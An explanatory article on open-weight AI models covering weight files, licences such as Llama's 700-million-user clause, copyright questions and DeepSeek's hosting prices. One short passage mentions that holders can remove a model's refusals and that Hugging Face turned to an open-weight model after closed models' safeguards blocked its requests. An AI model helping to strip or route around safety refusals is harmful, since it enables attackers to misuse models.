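# Open-weight AI models as a commercial asset: what weights are worth and who may use them

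## What model weights are and how access to them has value

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A language model, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, turns text into numbers and combines them with its weights in many layers of arithmetic to predict the text that comes next. Training gradually adjusts the weights until those predictions are good. The *Glossary* from NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, defines weights as "numerical parameters within an AI model" that help determine its output. The term includes the weights that developers save partway through training and those of later, adapted versions. Anyone who wants to run the model needs its weights and its code.

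A developer can keep a model's weights private or publish them. With a closed model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, the weights stay on the computers of the developer or its chosen partners, and customers send requests through an API, an interface between their software and those computers. Outsiders can download the weights of an open-weight model, though the licence may limit how they use them. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, from the software-industry analysts at RedMonk, tracks 96 models and classes 51% of them as open in some fashion.

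Use of open-weight models grew quickly in 2026. The industry measures and prices model use in tokens, which are short words or parts of words. Vercel, a web-hosting company, passes its customers' requests on to many models. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that the open-weight share of Vercel's tokens rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Vercel's customers are mostly software developers, and larger companies have moved more slowly. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026), several executives said they were still experimenting.

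### The file and the machines it needs

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is near the upper end of the size range. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its model card (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*). The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so it fits on an ordinary two-terabyte drive. Moonshot stores most of the weights at four bits, or half a byte, each, so 2.8 trillion of them take up about 1.4 terabytes. Scaling factors and parts kept at higher precision probably account for the rest.

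Running K3 takes a large server. Inference, which means using a trained model to produce output, generates text one token at a time. To do this quickly, the processors must hold the weights in their own memory. Moonshot divided much of K3 into 896 blocks called experts, of which 16 work on any one token, so only 104 billion parameters take part in each step. But the next token may need different experts, so all 2.8 trillion parameters stay loaded. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a free program for serving models, says K3 "can barely fit" in a single NVIDIA DGX B300, a server with eight large AI processors (GPUs). K3 needs at least 16 of the earlier B200 chips.

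Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google for phones and web browsers, needs several hundred times less memory. Google estimates that loading it takes 2.9 gigabytes at four bits per weight and 11.4 gigabytes at sixteen. A version for mobile hardware needs 1.1 gigabytes. These estimates leave out the extra memory long conversations need, and storing weights at fewer bits can reduce quality somewhat, but a recent laptop can run the model.

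### What a holder can do that an API customer cannot

Someone who holds a model's weights can decide where it runs, while an API customer only sends text and gets text back. Falconer (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better*, argues that this control lets hospitals, law firms and banks use AI, since they often cannot send their data to an outside company. Falconer works for Confluent, a data-software vendor with an interest in such customers, but they do face legal constraints on sharing data.

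The holder can also change the model. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular task or style. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning through their APIs, but they keep the tuned weights, so the customer cannot move the tuned model to another supplier. Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune the model, compress it or merge it with others, and publish the result as a derivative model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The chipmaker NVIDIA made the derivative *Kimi-K3-NVFP4* by compressing the weights of Moonshot's K3. Fine-tuning takes far more memory than inference, so few holders can do much of it with the largest models.

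People who can change a model can also remove its refusals. RedMonk recounts that Hugging Face, the main download site for open weights, asked closed models for help while it was under cyberattack. Their safeguards blocked the requests, so the company turned to GLM, a Chinese open-weight model. Attackers can also turn to open-weight models, and a developer cannot take back weights it has published.

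That permanence has commercial value too. The owner of a closed model can raise its price, alter it or withdraw it. If the owner alters or withdraws it, a customer who has spent months testing a product against that version must start again. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using the same version. They can also inspect the model by reading its weights and recording its internal activity as it runs, which few developers of closed models allow.

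Finally, a holder can sell access. On the day Moonshot published K3, Willison found seven companies offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts.

### Getting the file, being allowed to use it, affording to run it

People often use "open" to mean all three of these conditions, but a would-be user can meet any one of them and fail the other two.

Access to a model's weights depends on the developer's timing as well as its intentions. RedMonk finds that Chinese developers typically release weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American ones have often taken a hundred days or more. Meta announced a large Llama model called Behemoth but never released its weights.

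Permission to use model weights comes from the licence and from the law where the user works. Its legal basis is less firm than for ordinary software because, as RedMonk points out, it is not settled whether copyright covers weights at all. If it does not, a licence that rests on copyright alone has little legal force.

K3 is expensive to run. *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026), from the Belgian chip-research institute imec, tested it on a server with eight B300 chips. The server handled 16 coding sessions at once, and each ran roughly eight times slower than with Claude Code, the commercial service used as a baseline. For production traffic, vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide to running the model, recommends several machines. A student with a laptop can therefore download K3 and has permission to use it, but cannot run it. A large hosting company has the machines, but needs an agreement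 with Moonshot first. The student meets all three conditions for Gemma 4 E2B.

### Permissive licences, restricted licences and open source

A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, is a standard text that lets anyone use a work commercially, alter it and sell it in return for little more than keeping the copyright notice. Programmers wrote these licences for ordinary software long before language models existed. OpenAI chose Apache 2.0 for its gpt-oss models in 2025. Company lawyers already know such licences, so compliance costs almost nothing. A developer that releases a model under one gives up nearly every legal means of charging the people who build on it.

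A restricted licence lets people download weights but limits some uses, users or places. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* licence grants broad rights to run, alter and sell copies, but sets terms for large "Model as a Service" businesses, which sell third parties direct access to a model's inference or fine-tuning. Other licences forbid distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Distillation requires only outputs, not weights, so closed developers also worry about it and forbid it in their terms of service. Restricted licences also create work for users, who have to read the terms, check revenue or user numbers against the thresholds, and read the terms again when the next version comes out.

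Neither kind of licence makes a model open source under the definition maintained by the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, though some developers use the term more loosely. The initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) sets the test: people must be able to use, study, modify and share a system without asking permission. To meet it, an AI developer must release the weights, the training code, and either the training data or a detailed account of how it assembled that data. Most open-weight releases include only the weights and the code to run them. Olmo, from the research institute Ai2, includes all the parts, and researchers have used them to insert new facts into the training data and watch the model memorize and forget them. A company that has to explain where an output came from may need the training data, while one that only wants cheap summaries of its emails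 does not.

### Why copies are cheap and answers are not

Copying a weights file takes some storage and a network connection, and it leaves the original intact. But producing the original can cost up to hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. RedMonk quotes Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, as saying, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away."

Inference costs money every time because each token occupies expensive chips for a fraction of a second. In a test reported in SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B200*, one chip processed 3,976 tokens a second, or about 14.3 million an hour, while each user received 50 tokens a second. At a rental price of $1.73 an hour, that comes to $0.12 per million tokens. Giving each user 200 tokens a second raised the cost to $0.49 per million, since a chip serves fewer people at that speed. These figures count both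 the tokens the model reads and those it writes, so they are not directly comparable with the $15 per million output tokens that Moonshot charges.

They also assume that the chip is kept busy. An office sends most of its requests during working hours but pays for its hardware around the clock. Average GPU use for such in-house services is 15 to 22%, according to published data cited by imec. At 20%, each token costs five times as much as it would on a chip in constant use.

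### From developer to end user

Xu and colleagues describe a chain in which a developer supplies a model, a second firm adapts it into a product, and end users buy the product. Open weights allow another business within this chain, the hosting company, which runs models on its own or rented computers and sells access to them.

RedMonk calls open weights "a tactic, not a business model". A developer can publish weights and still sell inference, as Moonshot does through its own API and Alibaba does by charging to run Qwen in its cloud. A developer may also earn money from consulting, cloud services or hardware that sell better when good models are free.

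A hosting company doesn't pay to train the model. It earns the difference between the token price and the cost of its chips, and because it serves many customers, it can keep those chips busier than an office running its own can. Whether buyers share in the gain depends on competition. When K3 came out, most of the seven hosts on OpenRouter charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so the extra sellers hardly lowered the price at first.

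The product maker gets a cheaper input, a choice of suppliers and some protection from those suppliers. An executive at the software company SmartBear told Kulp that open-weight models appealed because of their cost and response speed, and because they avoid the risk that an AI lab will launch a competing product. End users gain if the savings lead to lower prices or better products, or if their data is processed closer to them. Those with a small enough task can run a model on their own phone without going through the rest of the chain.

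### A formula for the user's gain

What access to weights is worth to one user over a year can be written as

**G = (p − c) × V + K − S**

where *p* is the price per token of the best alternative, *c* the user's own cost per token, *V* the number of tokens, *K* the value of control, and *S* the cost of set-up and compliance. The alternative has to do the same job. On imec's 64 coding tasks, a model small enough for a single GPU solved roughly a third, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 solved 40, so the small model's low running cost is not a saving for someone who needs the other tasks done. For a firm thinking of buying its own machines, the best alternative is often a hosting company with the same weights, and the gap between *p* and *c* is then much narrower than a comparison with a closed model suggests.

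*The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published by Ornn, a company that sells data on computing prices, reports that the cheapest open-weight model comparable in ability to a closed model completed a task at about one fifth of the cost. Output tokens cost $0.12 to $0.35 per million on rented hardware in constant use.

Suppose a firm needs a trillion output tokens a year, can buy them for $2 per million, and would spend $500,000 a year on set-up and compliance to run a model itself. (All the inputs in this example are invented except Ornn's.) At Ornn's upper figure of $0.35 per million, the firm saves $1.65 million on tokens and comes out $1.15 million ahead, before counting any value of control. If its chips are busy only 20% of the time, its own cost rises to $1.75 per million, the saving shrinks to $250,000, and the firm loses $250,000 a year unless control is worth at least that much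 to it. This fits imec's advice that buying GPUs will probably not save money, and that a better reason to buy them is having data that cannot leave the building.

*G* is the most that a user would pay for access. A developer of open weights usually collects far less, because users can download the weights for free or buy inference from any host that the licence permits, and competition among hosts pushes the price towards their running costs. When another company releases an equally good model, *p* falls, so the first model adds less to what users already had, even though they are better off overall.

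The formula does not include training cost, because the developer has spent that money before anyone uses the model, and users gain nothing extra from a model because it was expensive to make. Training cost can still affect later releases, since a company that expects to recover too little of it may keep its next model closed. RedMonk suggests that this may explain some of the recent moves from open to closed licences.

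How much a developer can charge also depends on how hard it is for customers to switch models. A product maker learns one model's behavior and weak points, and part of that knowledge is useless with another. Xu and colleagues study this with a two-period mathematical model in which a rival developer appears in the second period. "Openness" here covers documentation, tools and rights as well as weights. If the product maker learns little that is specific to the first model, the developer does best with full openness and a high fee, and lets the customer go when the rival arrives. If the product maker learns more, the developer keeps the fee high and restricts openness to make switching harder. If the product maker learns a great deal, the developer lowers the fee to build up use, and can be more open again because that experience makes the customer likely to stay. A rule that forces full openness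 can then backfire, because a developer that can no longer keep the customer gives up the low fee and charges more before the rival arrives. That result weakens, and can vanish, if the product maker's experience carries over to the rival's model.

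## Llama: a licence free for most firms and closed to the largest

Meta released its first large language model, LLaMA, in February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted the files publicly on the message board 4chan. Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice over a tool for downloading the leaked files, but copies kept circulating, and programmers soon had the model running on laptops. The university researchers who fine-tuned LLaMA to make the chatbot Vicuna respected Meta's terms by publishing only the differences between their weights and the originals, so their download was useless to anyone without Meta's files.

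Llama 2 followed in July 2023 with a licence that allowed commercial use. SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide* describes the change as a move from "research only" to commercial use with a restriction on scale. Meta kept similar terms up to Llama 4, released in April 2025.

Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, was closed. At its launch in April 2026, only selected partners could reach it through an API, which made it more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, according to Fortune (2026). Meta said it hoped to open later versions. In July it began selling access to Muse Spark 1.1, its first paid model service for businesses. The price was $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, according to Quartz (2026).

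Meta has since published some of the Muse weights. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, as Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced. The download page *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* lists a compressed text version of 16.8 gigabytes, which fits on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Meta promised the same day to release the weights of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

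Those did not come out until 15 October. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies them as the model Meta now calls Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model has 816 billion parameters and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. The announcement also says that a new Muse Model License has "limited commercial terms" and lets "many developers" pay nothing, but it does not specify who has to pay. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that the more advanced Muse Wonder remains closed.

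### The 700-million-user clause

The best-known clause of the Llama licence denies rights to any company whose products, together with those of its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the model's release. Such a company must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may grant or refuse "in its sole discretion". The clause sets no price or criteria. Its wording is the same in Meta's *LLAMA 2 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2023) and *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025), apart from the version number.

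Users are counted once per version. The relevant month was June 2023 for Llama 2 (Fortune, 2023) and March 2025 for Llama 4. A start-up that passes 700 million users a year after a version's release keeps its rights to that version but would need Meta's permission for the next one. A company that was over the limit at release still needs permission if it later shrinks. The licence is less clear about a company over the limit that buys a small licensee after the release date.

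All of a company's users count towards the threshold, including those who never use a Llama feature. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* adds that users of hardware devices count too, which puts Apple above the threshold. Google, Microsoft and TikTok's owner ByteDance were also above it, and all four compete with Meta for advertising, for users' time or for control of the devices that run Meta's apps. OpenAI, whose models competed most directly with Llama, was well below the threshold in June 2023, so the clause did not cover it, though the licence restricted it in another way.

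Since the test is based on users rather than revenue, a business-software company with billions in sales but few individual users can sell access to Llama without asking Meta. Moonshot's later licence for Kimi K3 uses a revenue threshold instead. Meta lists Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure among Llama's hosts, so those two presumably have separate agreements. A court filing by authors who were suing Meta, unsealed in March 2025, stated that Meta receives a share of the revenue companies earn from hosting Llama.

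A large company is exempt from the threshold only when it receives Llama inside a finished product from another licensee. Apple could buy accounting software with Llama built in, but could not put Llama into the iPhone without Meta's consent.

### Names, outputs and forbidden uses

For credit, Llama 2's licence required only that anyone passing on the model include the agreement and a short copyright notice. Meta added branding requirements with Llama 3 in April 2024. Products that contain the model must "prominently display" a line saying what they were built with, and the name of any published model made from Llama must begin with "Llama". Meta says a mention on the last page of a four-page article would not be prominent enough.

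These rules apply to companies of any size, but they matter most to those building a brand. A start-up has to tell its customers which free model its product is built on, and some of them may then use that model directly. NVIDIA followed the naming rule with Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B. The Chinese company DeepSeek did not when it named a model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which has "Llama" near the end instead of at the start.

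The Llama 2 licence had a clause aimed at rival developers, which barred everyone from using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model, except versions of Llama 2. The clause applied to OpenAI and Google, but also to a doctoral student who wanted to use Llama 2 to write training examples for a small model from a different family. Meta reads the old ban more broadly, as covering the training of any other AI model, "LLM or otherwise", although the licence mentions only language models.

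Meta dropped the ban in July 2024. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell's marked-up comparison, *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), shows the clause deleted and the naming rule extended to models trained on Llama's outputs. A competitor may now train its own model on text generated by Llama 3.1, provided that the published model's name starts with "Llama". That condition may deter a large laboratory with an established brand almost as much as the ban did. The rule covers only models that a company distributes or makes available, so it doesn't apply to a model the company keeps to itself.

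Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which is part of the licence, forbids a long list of uses. Many are already crimes, but the list also covers whole lines of business, including military work, the nuclear industry and the operation of critical infrastructure. An electricity company may use Llama to answer customers' emails, but not to manage the grid. The policy also forbids removing safety measures, so removing a Llama model's refusals is a breach.

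In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for military use, which Meta called unauthorised. Days later Meta announced an exception to its rules that allowed US defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama.

A company also loses its licence on the day it sues Meta, or anyone else, claiming that Llama or its outputs infringe the company's patents, copyrights or other intellectual property. A publisher that has built its archive search on Llama would have to weigh the loss of its licence before suing.

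### Where the licensee is based

The licence grants "worldwide" rights, but the acceptable-use policy withholds Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. Both Llama 4 models that Meta released are multimodal, so the exclusion covers the whole family. Llama 3.2 had a similar exclusion. Meta told the news site Axios in July 2024 that it would hold back multimodal models because of the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation.

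The exclusion depends on where the developer is based. According to Meta, a Boston company may build a product on Llama 4, sell it in France and have engineers in its Paris office work on it. A Paris company may not build the same product, though it may use the Boston company's. This puts European developers at a disadvantage in their own market but has little effect on European consumers. If Meta's concern was regulation, the arrangement shifts the duties of offering a product in Europe to the firms that sell there.

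MiniMax, a Chinese developer, set wider geographic limits on its video model H3 in 2026. The licence excludes the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, according to Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), a Chinese article on the tightening of open-model licences. MiniMax attributed the American exclusion to a lawsuit in which Hollywood studios accuse it of infringing their copyright with generated video, and the other three mainly to regulations that are still changing. Organisations in the excluded places can apply for separate permission if they commit to compliance measures.

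Both companies were limiting legal exposure, and neither exclusion has an obvious commercial motive. MiniMax gave up free adoption in some of the richest markets for video production, which suggests it took the risk seriously. A territorial clause mainly affects companies that check licences before they build, because it does not stop anyone from downloading the model. It may also help the developer argue in court that it never offered the model in the excluded country.

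### What legal right stands behind the licence

A copyright licence works because copying without permission is unlawful. The owner permits copying on certain conditions, and anyone who breaks them infringes the copyright. RedMonk notes that courts have not settled whether this applies to weights.

The first argument against copyright in model weights is that they have no human author. American law protects original works by human authors, but an optimisation program sets the billions of weights, adjusting each one to reduce prediction errors. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court refused copyright for a picture whose owner had named a machine as its only author. The cost of training doesn't qualify weights for copyright either, since the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, that effort without creativity earns no protection.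 Copyright also excludes methods and systems, which weights may resemble because developers value them for what they do.

Developers can reply that people shape the weights throughout by selecting and mixing the training data, designing the network, writing example answers and deciding which behaviour to reward. On this view the weights resemble a photograph, where a machine records the image but a person's choices determine what it shows. *Thaler* left open how much human contribution is enough. Weights also arguably fit the statutory definition of a computer program, a set of instructions used "directly or indirectly" in a computer to bring about a result. The weak point in the argument from human choices is that an engineer who changes the data mix cannot foresee what will happen to any particular weight.

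European law has a separate right that protects investment in databases, even those that involve no creativity. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2004 that this covers money spent on collecting existing data, not on creating it. Because developers create their weights, the right may not protect them.

The best-known rulings on copyright and weights concern whether a model contains other people's works. In Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the High Court in London held in November 2025 that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy, because they did not store the pictures used in training. A week later a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that this counted as reproducing them. Neither court had to decide whether the developer held copyright in its own weights.

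If a copyright claim fails, Meta can still rely on contract. The Llama licence seems drafted with this in mind. It grants permission under Meta's "intellectual property or other rights", without specifying copyright, and treats clicking "I Accept", or just using the model, as agreement. *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) is a precedent for enforcing such terms. An American appeals court upheld the licence that came with a telephone directory on disk against a customer who had put the listings online, even though the court assumed that the listings had no copyright.

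But a contract generally binds only the people who made it. The same judgment says that someone who finds a copy of the disk in the street is not bound by the publisher's terms. Suppose a developer downloads Llama 4, merges it with another model and posts the result under a new name, leaving out Meta's licence, and a company then builds a product on it. If Meta has copyright, it can act against both, even if the company had never heard of Llama. If Meta has only a contract, it can sue the developer, but the company has agreed to nothing. The clause about agreement through use does not bind the company either, because courts usually want evidence that the user had a fair chance to see the terms. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), an appeals court refused to enforce terms that people would have found only by scrolling past the download button.

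Contract is also weaker because Meta would have to show a loss to win damages, which is hard for a product it gives away. Some American courts have also rejected contract claims that amount to copyright claims. In 2022 an appeals court rejected for that reason a claim by the lyrics site Genius that Google had breached the site's terms of use by copying its transcriptions. A duty to display "Built with Llama" may survive that objection better than a plain ban on copying, since copyright provides no equivalent right.

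These doubts matter less for the 700-million-user clause than for the rules on naming and acceptable use. Apple and Google have large legal departments, could hardly use Llama at scale without Meta noticing, and could not claim ignorance of the terms. The naming and acceptable-use rules depend on thousands of small or anonymous users, many of whom got their copy from someone else.

### Meta's reasons for opening and closing

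When Meta announced Llama 2, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that open source "enables many more developers to build with new technology", as Fortune reported. His reasons in a public letter in July 2024 were more commercial. Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed model, as it already depended on Apple's rules for iPhone apps. It expected outside developers to improve the tools around Llama. And Meta, which paid for the training with advertising revenue, lost little by giving the model away, since "selling access to AI models isn't our business model".

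That last reason no longer fully holds, because Meta has been selling access to Muse since July 2026. It charges for access to Muse Spark 1.2 and also publishes its weights, so it competes with every host that runs them.

Meta has explained more briefly why it keeps some models closed. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that more powerful AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. In October 2026 Alexandr Wang, the head of Meta's AI laboratory, said that the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, according to Kitson. The safety argument is plausible because nobody can recall weights once they are released, but Meta's AI business has also started to charge for access, which gives it a commercial reason to keep its best model closed. Meta has not published figures showing how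 much each reason mattered.

Meta's public statements have stayed closer to the earlier position. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* quotes an essay published with Glimmer in August 2026, in which Zuckerberg calls "balance of power" the foundation of safety. Kitson also reports that Zuckerberg said on a podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret, although Meta does the same with Muse Wonder.

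Kitson also suggests a regulatory motive, since the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models that pose no systemic risk from some of its documentation duties. That motive fits Glimmer better than Muse Spark Open. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines deny the exemption to models whose licences restrict use above a certain number of users, so models under the Llama licence would not qualify, and Muse Spark Open may not either if its commercial terms are similar.

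### Releasing first and closing later

Open weights make it easier to enter the market for AI products because a start-up can download a model instead of training its own or depending on a closed developer. In July 2024 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, wrote in a non-binding statement, *On Open-Weights Foundation Models*, that such models could drive innovation, reduce costs and widen consumer choice. In a June 2023 article, also non-binding, staff had warned that a company can use openness to attract business and build scale, then close its system once customers depend on it.

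Software companies had already done something similar. Huxiu reports that MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp all tightened their licences after cloud companies began selling hosted versions of their free programs. Some users of HashiCorp's Terraform responded by taking the last open version and developing it themselves under the name OpenTofu. Llama users can also keep the last open version and fine-tune it, but building a real successor is harder because it needs a new training run. Meta did not publish the training data, and users would have to fund the run themselves.

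Meta has limited power to change the terms for models it has already released. The Llama 4 licence has no expiry date, and Meta can terminate it only for a breach, though it ends automatically for licensees who sue. Meta might be able to change the terms through the acceptable-use policy, which is on a web page it can edit, but the licence gives it no express right to bind existing users to a new version. The greater risk is that the model becomes outdated. A company that built on Llama 4 in April 2025 could still run it in April 2026, but it could not download Meta's next major model or, in most cases, use it through an API.

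Glimmer came sixteen months after Llama 4, and a licence for one version does not oblige the developer to publish the next. Customers who wanted newer weights in the meantime had to move to another developer's model, and many apparently did. RedMonk cites a report that Chinese open-weight models grew from 4.5% of business token use on the marketplace OpenRouter in early 2025 to 63% in the summer of 2026. These figures cover only one marketplace and do not show how many buyers came from Llama, but they suggest that Meta had not locked its users in. Those who switched still had to repeat their testing and fine-tuning on the new model.

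## DeepSeek: unrestricted weights and the price of running a model

DeepSeek is a company in Hangzhou that Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. It published the weights of V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, at Christmas 2024, and those of R1 on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek built R1 by training V3's base model to write out its reasoning before answering. In mathematics and programming, R1 roughly equalled o1, the best reasoning model OpenAI then sold to the public.

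V3 first came with DeepSeek's own licence, which allowed commercial use but ruled out some applications, including military ones. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, so any host could sell access to it without an agreement with DeepSeek. DeepSeek also expressly welcomed rivals training their own models on R1's outputs. It used those outputs itself to fine-tune six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families, which it also published. In March 2025 it released an updated V3, also under the MIT licence.

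### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 put the training cost at $5.576 million. Xinmin Weekly (2025), a Shanghai magazine, compared that with $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o, although OpenAI has not published its costs.

DeepSeek estimated its training cost at $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million hours of GPU time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The main training run used nearly all of those hours. About 119,000 were spent teaching the model to handle longer texts, and about 5,000 on the final tuning.

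The report stated that the $5.576 million figure left out earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. The figure also left out salaries and the price of building a computing cluster. R1 needed further training, which DeepSeek later priced at $294,000. So $5.576 million is roughly what a team that already had the data, the code and the right settings would have paid to rent the hardware to repeat V3's final run. It is a poor guide to what a company would have to spend to become capable of making V3.

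### The fall in Nvidia's shares

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost more than half a trillion dollars of market value. Accounts differ on which DeepSeek release caused the drop. RedMonk counts from the publication of V3's weights 33 days earlier, while a blog post, kuber.studio's *DeepSeeks Plan for AGI is the Costco Hot Dog*, credits R1, released a week earlier. DeepSeek's free app had also just reached the top of Apple's US download chart.

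The fall in Nvidia's market value reflected lower expectations of its future profits from chips, not the worth of R1's weights. Investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips if they could train a strong model so cheaply. A closed model with the same reported training cost would have given them the same reason to sell. Neither DeepSeek nor R1's users received the money that Nvidia's shareholders lost.

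The fear was doubtful because cheaper models can increase token use enough to raise demand for chips. Nvidia's shares regained about 9% the next day, and RedMonk describes the loss as temporary.

### How hosts compete on the same weights

Two hosts that run the same weights sell nearly the same product. Suppose each spends $1 to process a million tokens and the first charges $3. The second can charge $2.50, take the first one's customers and still make $1.50. The first then cuts its price to $2, and the cuts continue until the price is close to $1. That dollar covers chips, electricity, staff and enough profit to keep a host in business, but nothing for training, which neither host paid for. The owner of a closed model faces this competition only if it lets another company sell the model.

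This works only if customers can switch hosts. OpenRouter has a setting that picks the cheapest host for each request. The CUNY AI Lab, which provides AI tools at the City University of New York, buys access to open-weight models through Amazon, Cloudflare and OpenRouter, and can change supplier without changing the model.

In practice, hosts have different costs. The price tends towards the cost of the most expensive host whose machines customers still need, and hosts with lower costs keep the difference. If there are too few chips to meet demand, the price can stay well above cost until somebody adds more. Prices can also vary between hosts because they differ in speed, reliability, location and how much they compress the weights.

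### Illustration: one server at two loads

The figures in this example are invented. A server costs $20 an hour, whether or not anyone uses it, and can produce 20 million tokens an hour. At full load, a million tokens cost $1. At one-tenth load the server produces 2 million tokens an hour for the same $20, so a million tokens cost $10. In general:

**cost per million tokens = hourly cost ÷ (millions of tokens per hour at full load × share of capacity in use)**

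If a host sells the same model's tokens for $2 per million, a firm with its own server must keep it at least half busy to match that price. At the average use of 15 to 22% that imec cites for in-house services, the firm would pay between $4.55 and $6.67 per million tokens.

A host can lower its cost per token by serving customers who are busy at different times. If an office in Shanghai fills the server only from nine to five on weekdays, the server runs for 40 of the week's 168 hours, and a million tokens cost $4.20. In winter, a London office with the same hours opens as the Shanghai office closes, and a San Francisco office opens as the London office closes. If all three share the server, it runs for 120 hours and the cost falls to $1.40.

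Hosts can also charge less when customers are willing to wait. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* lists a price of $3.96 per million output tokens for an immediate answer and $1.98 for one within 24 hours. The longer window lets the host run the work when its machines would otherwise be idle. In a March 2025 description of its system, DeepSeek said it used spare capacity at night by moving servers from customers' requests to research.

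Most firms cannot keep a server fully used in these ways. The exceptions are firms with steady work around the clock, such as one that processes a large archive, and firms that already own suitable machines.

### New weights and a higher price

DeepSeek released preview versions of its V4 models in April 2026. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash has 284 billion, according to Beijing Business Today's *闲时最高涨5倍 DeepSeek告别“极致性价比* (2026), a Chinese news report on the later price rise. V4-Pro's list price was $3.48 per million output tokens, but DeepSeek offered 75% off from the start and made the resulting price of $0.87 permanent on 31 May, according to VibecodedThis' *DeepSeek's V4-Pro Discount Is Now the Official Price* (2026).

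That cut set off a price war in China, according to *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026). By the end of June, DeepSeek was planning to charge $1.77 at busy times.

Huxiu reports that on 13 August DeepSeek published the weights of the finished V4-Pro under the MIT licence and announced that its output price would rise from 6 yuan ($0.87) per million tokens to 27 yuan ($3.96) at peak times and 13.5 yuan ($1.98) off-peak. The new peak price was only 14% above April's list price. For comparison, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026) gives $50 as the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

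The price of cached input rose most, from 0.025 to 0.3 yuan per million tokens at peak. Cached input is text that the server has recently processed and can reuse, such as the earlier part of a conversation. A coding agent resends its long history at every step, so this small charge can add up.

How much a customer's costs rose depended on the time of day. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* sets peak hours at 9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time on weekdays. Office hours in the United States fall entirely outside the peak, so an American firm working those hours would see its output price slightly more than double, while a Chinese firm working its own office hours would pay four and a half times the earlier price.

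Rai reports that DeepSeek told customers it was changing prices "to allocate resources more reasonably". Charging half price on nights and weekends makes sense for a company that is short of chips during the day but has idle ones at night. Customers who disliked the new prices could use the same weights through another host.

### Can other hosts match DeepSeek's costs?

DeepSeek took outside investment for the first time in May 2026, raising 50 billion yuan, 40% of it from its founder, Liang Wenfeng. A transcript of Liang's four-hour meeting with the investors later circulated in China, and The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* translated extracts. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the transcript.

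In the Chinese transcript, Liang says DeepSeek sets its prices so that a server earns back its purchase price in ten months. Liang calls this a sixfold profit, which is consistent with a server that lasts five years. Liang argues that other companies could not make money running DeepSeek's models at that price because they "cannot" get their costs so low. Even Alibaba's or Tencent's costs would be several times higher, according to Liang. Liang adds that open weights would become a problem if DeepSeek wanted a hundredfold profit. A host with twenty times DeepSeek's costs could then undercut it.

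On this account, rivals' costs limit what DeepSeek can charge, and it profits by running the model more efficiently than they can. DeepSeek's own figures from March 2025 partly support this. Renting the chips that served V3 and R1 for one day would have cost $87,072, and DeepSeek would have earned $562,027 if it had charged R1's full price for all of that day's tokens. It acknowledged that its real income was much lower because the app was free and V3 was cheaper than R1.

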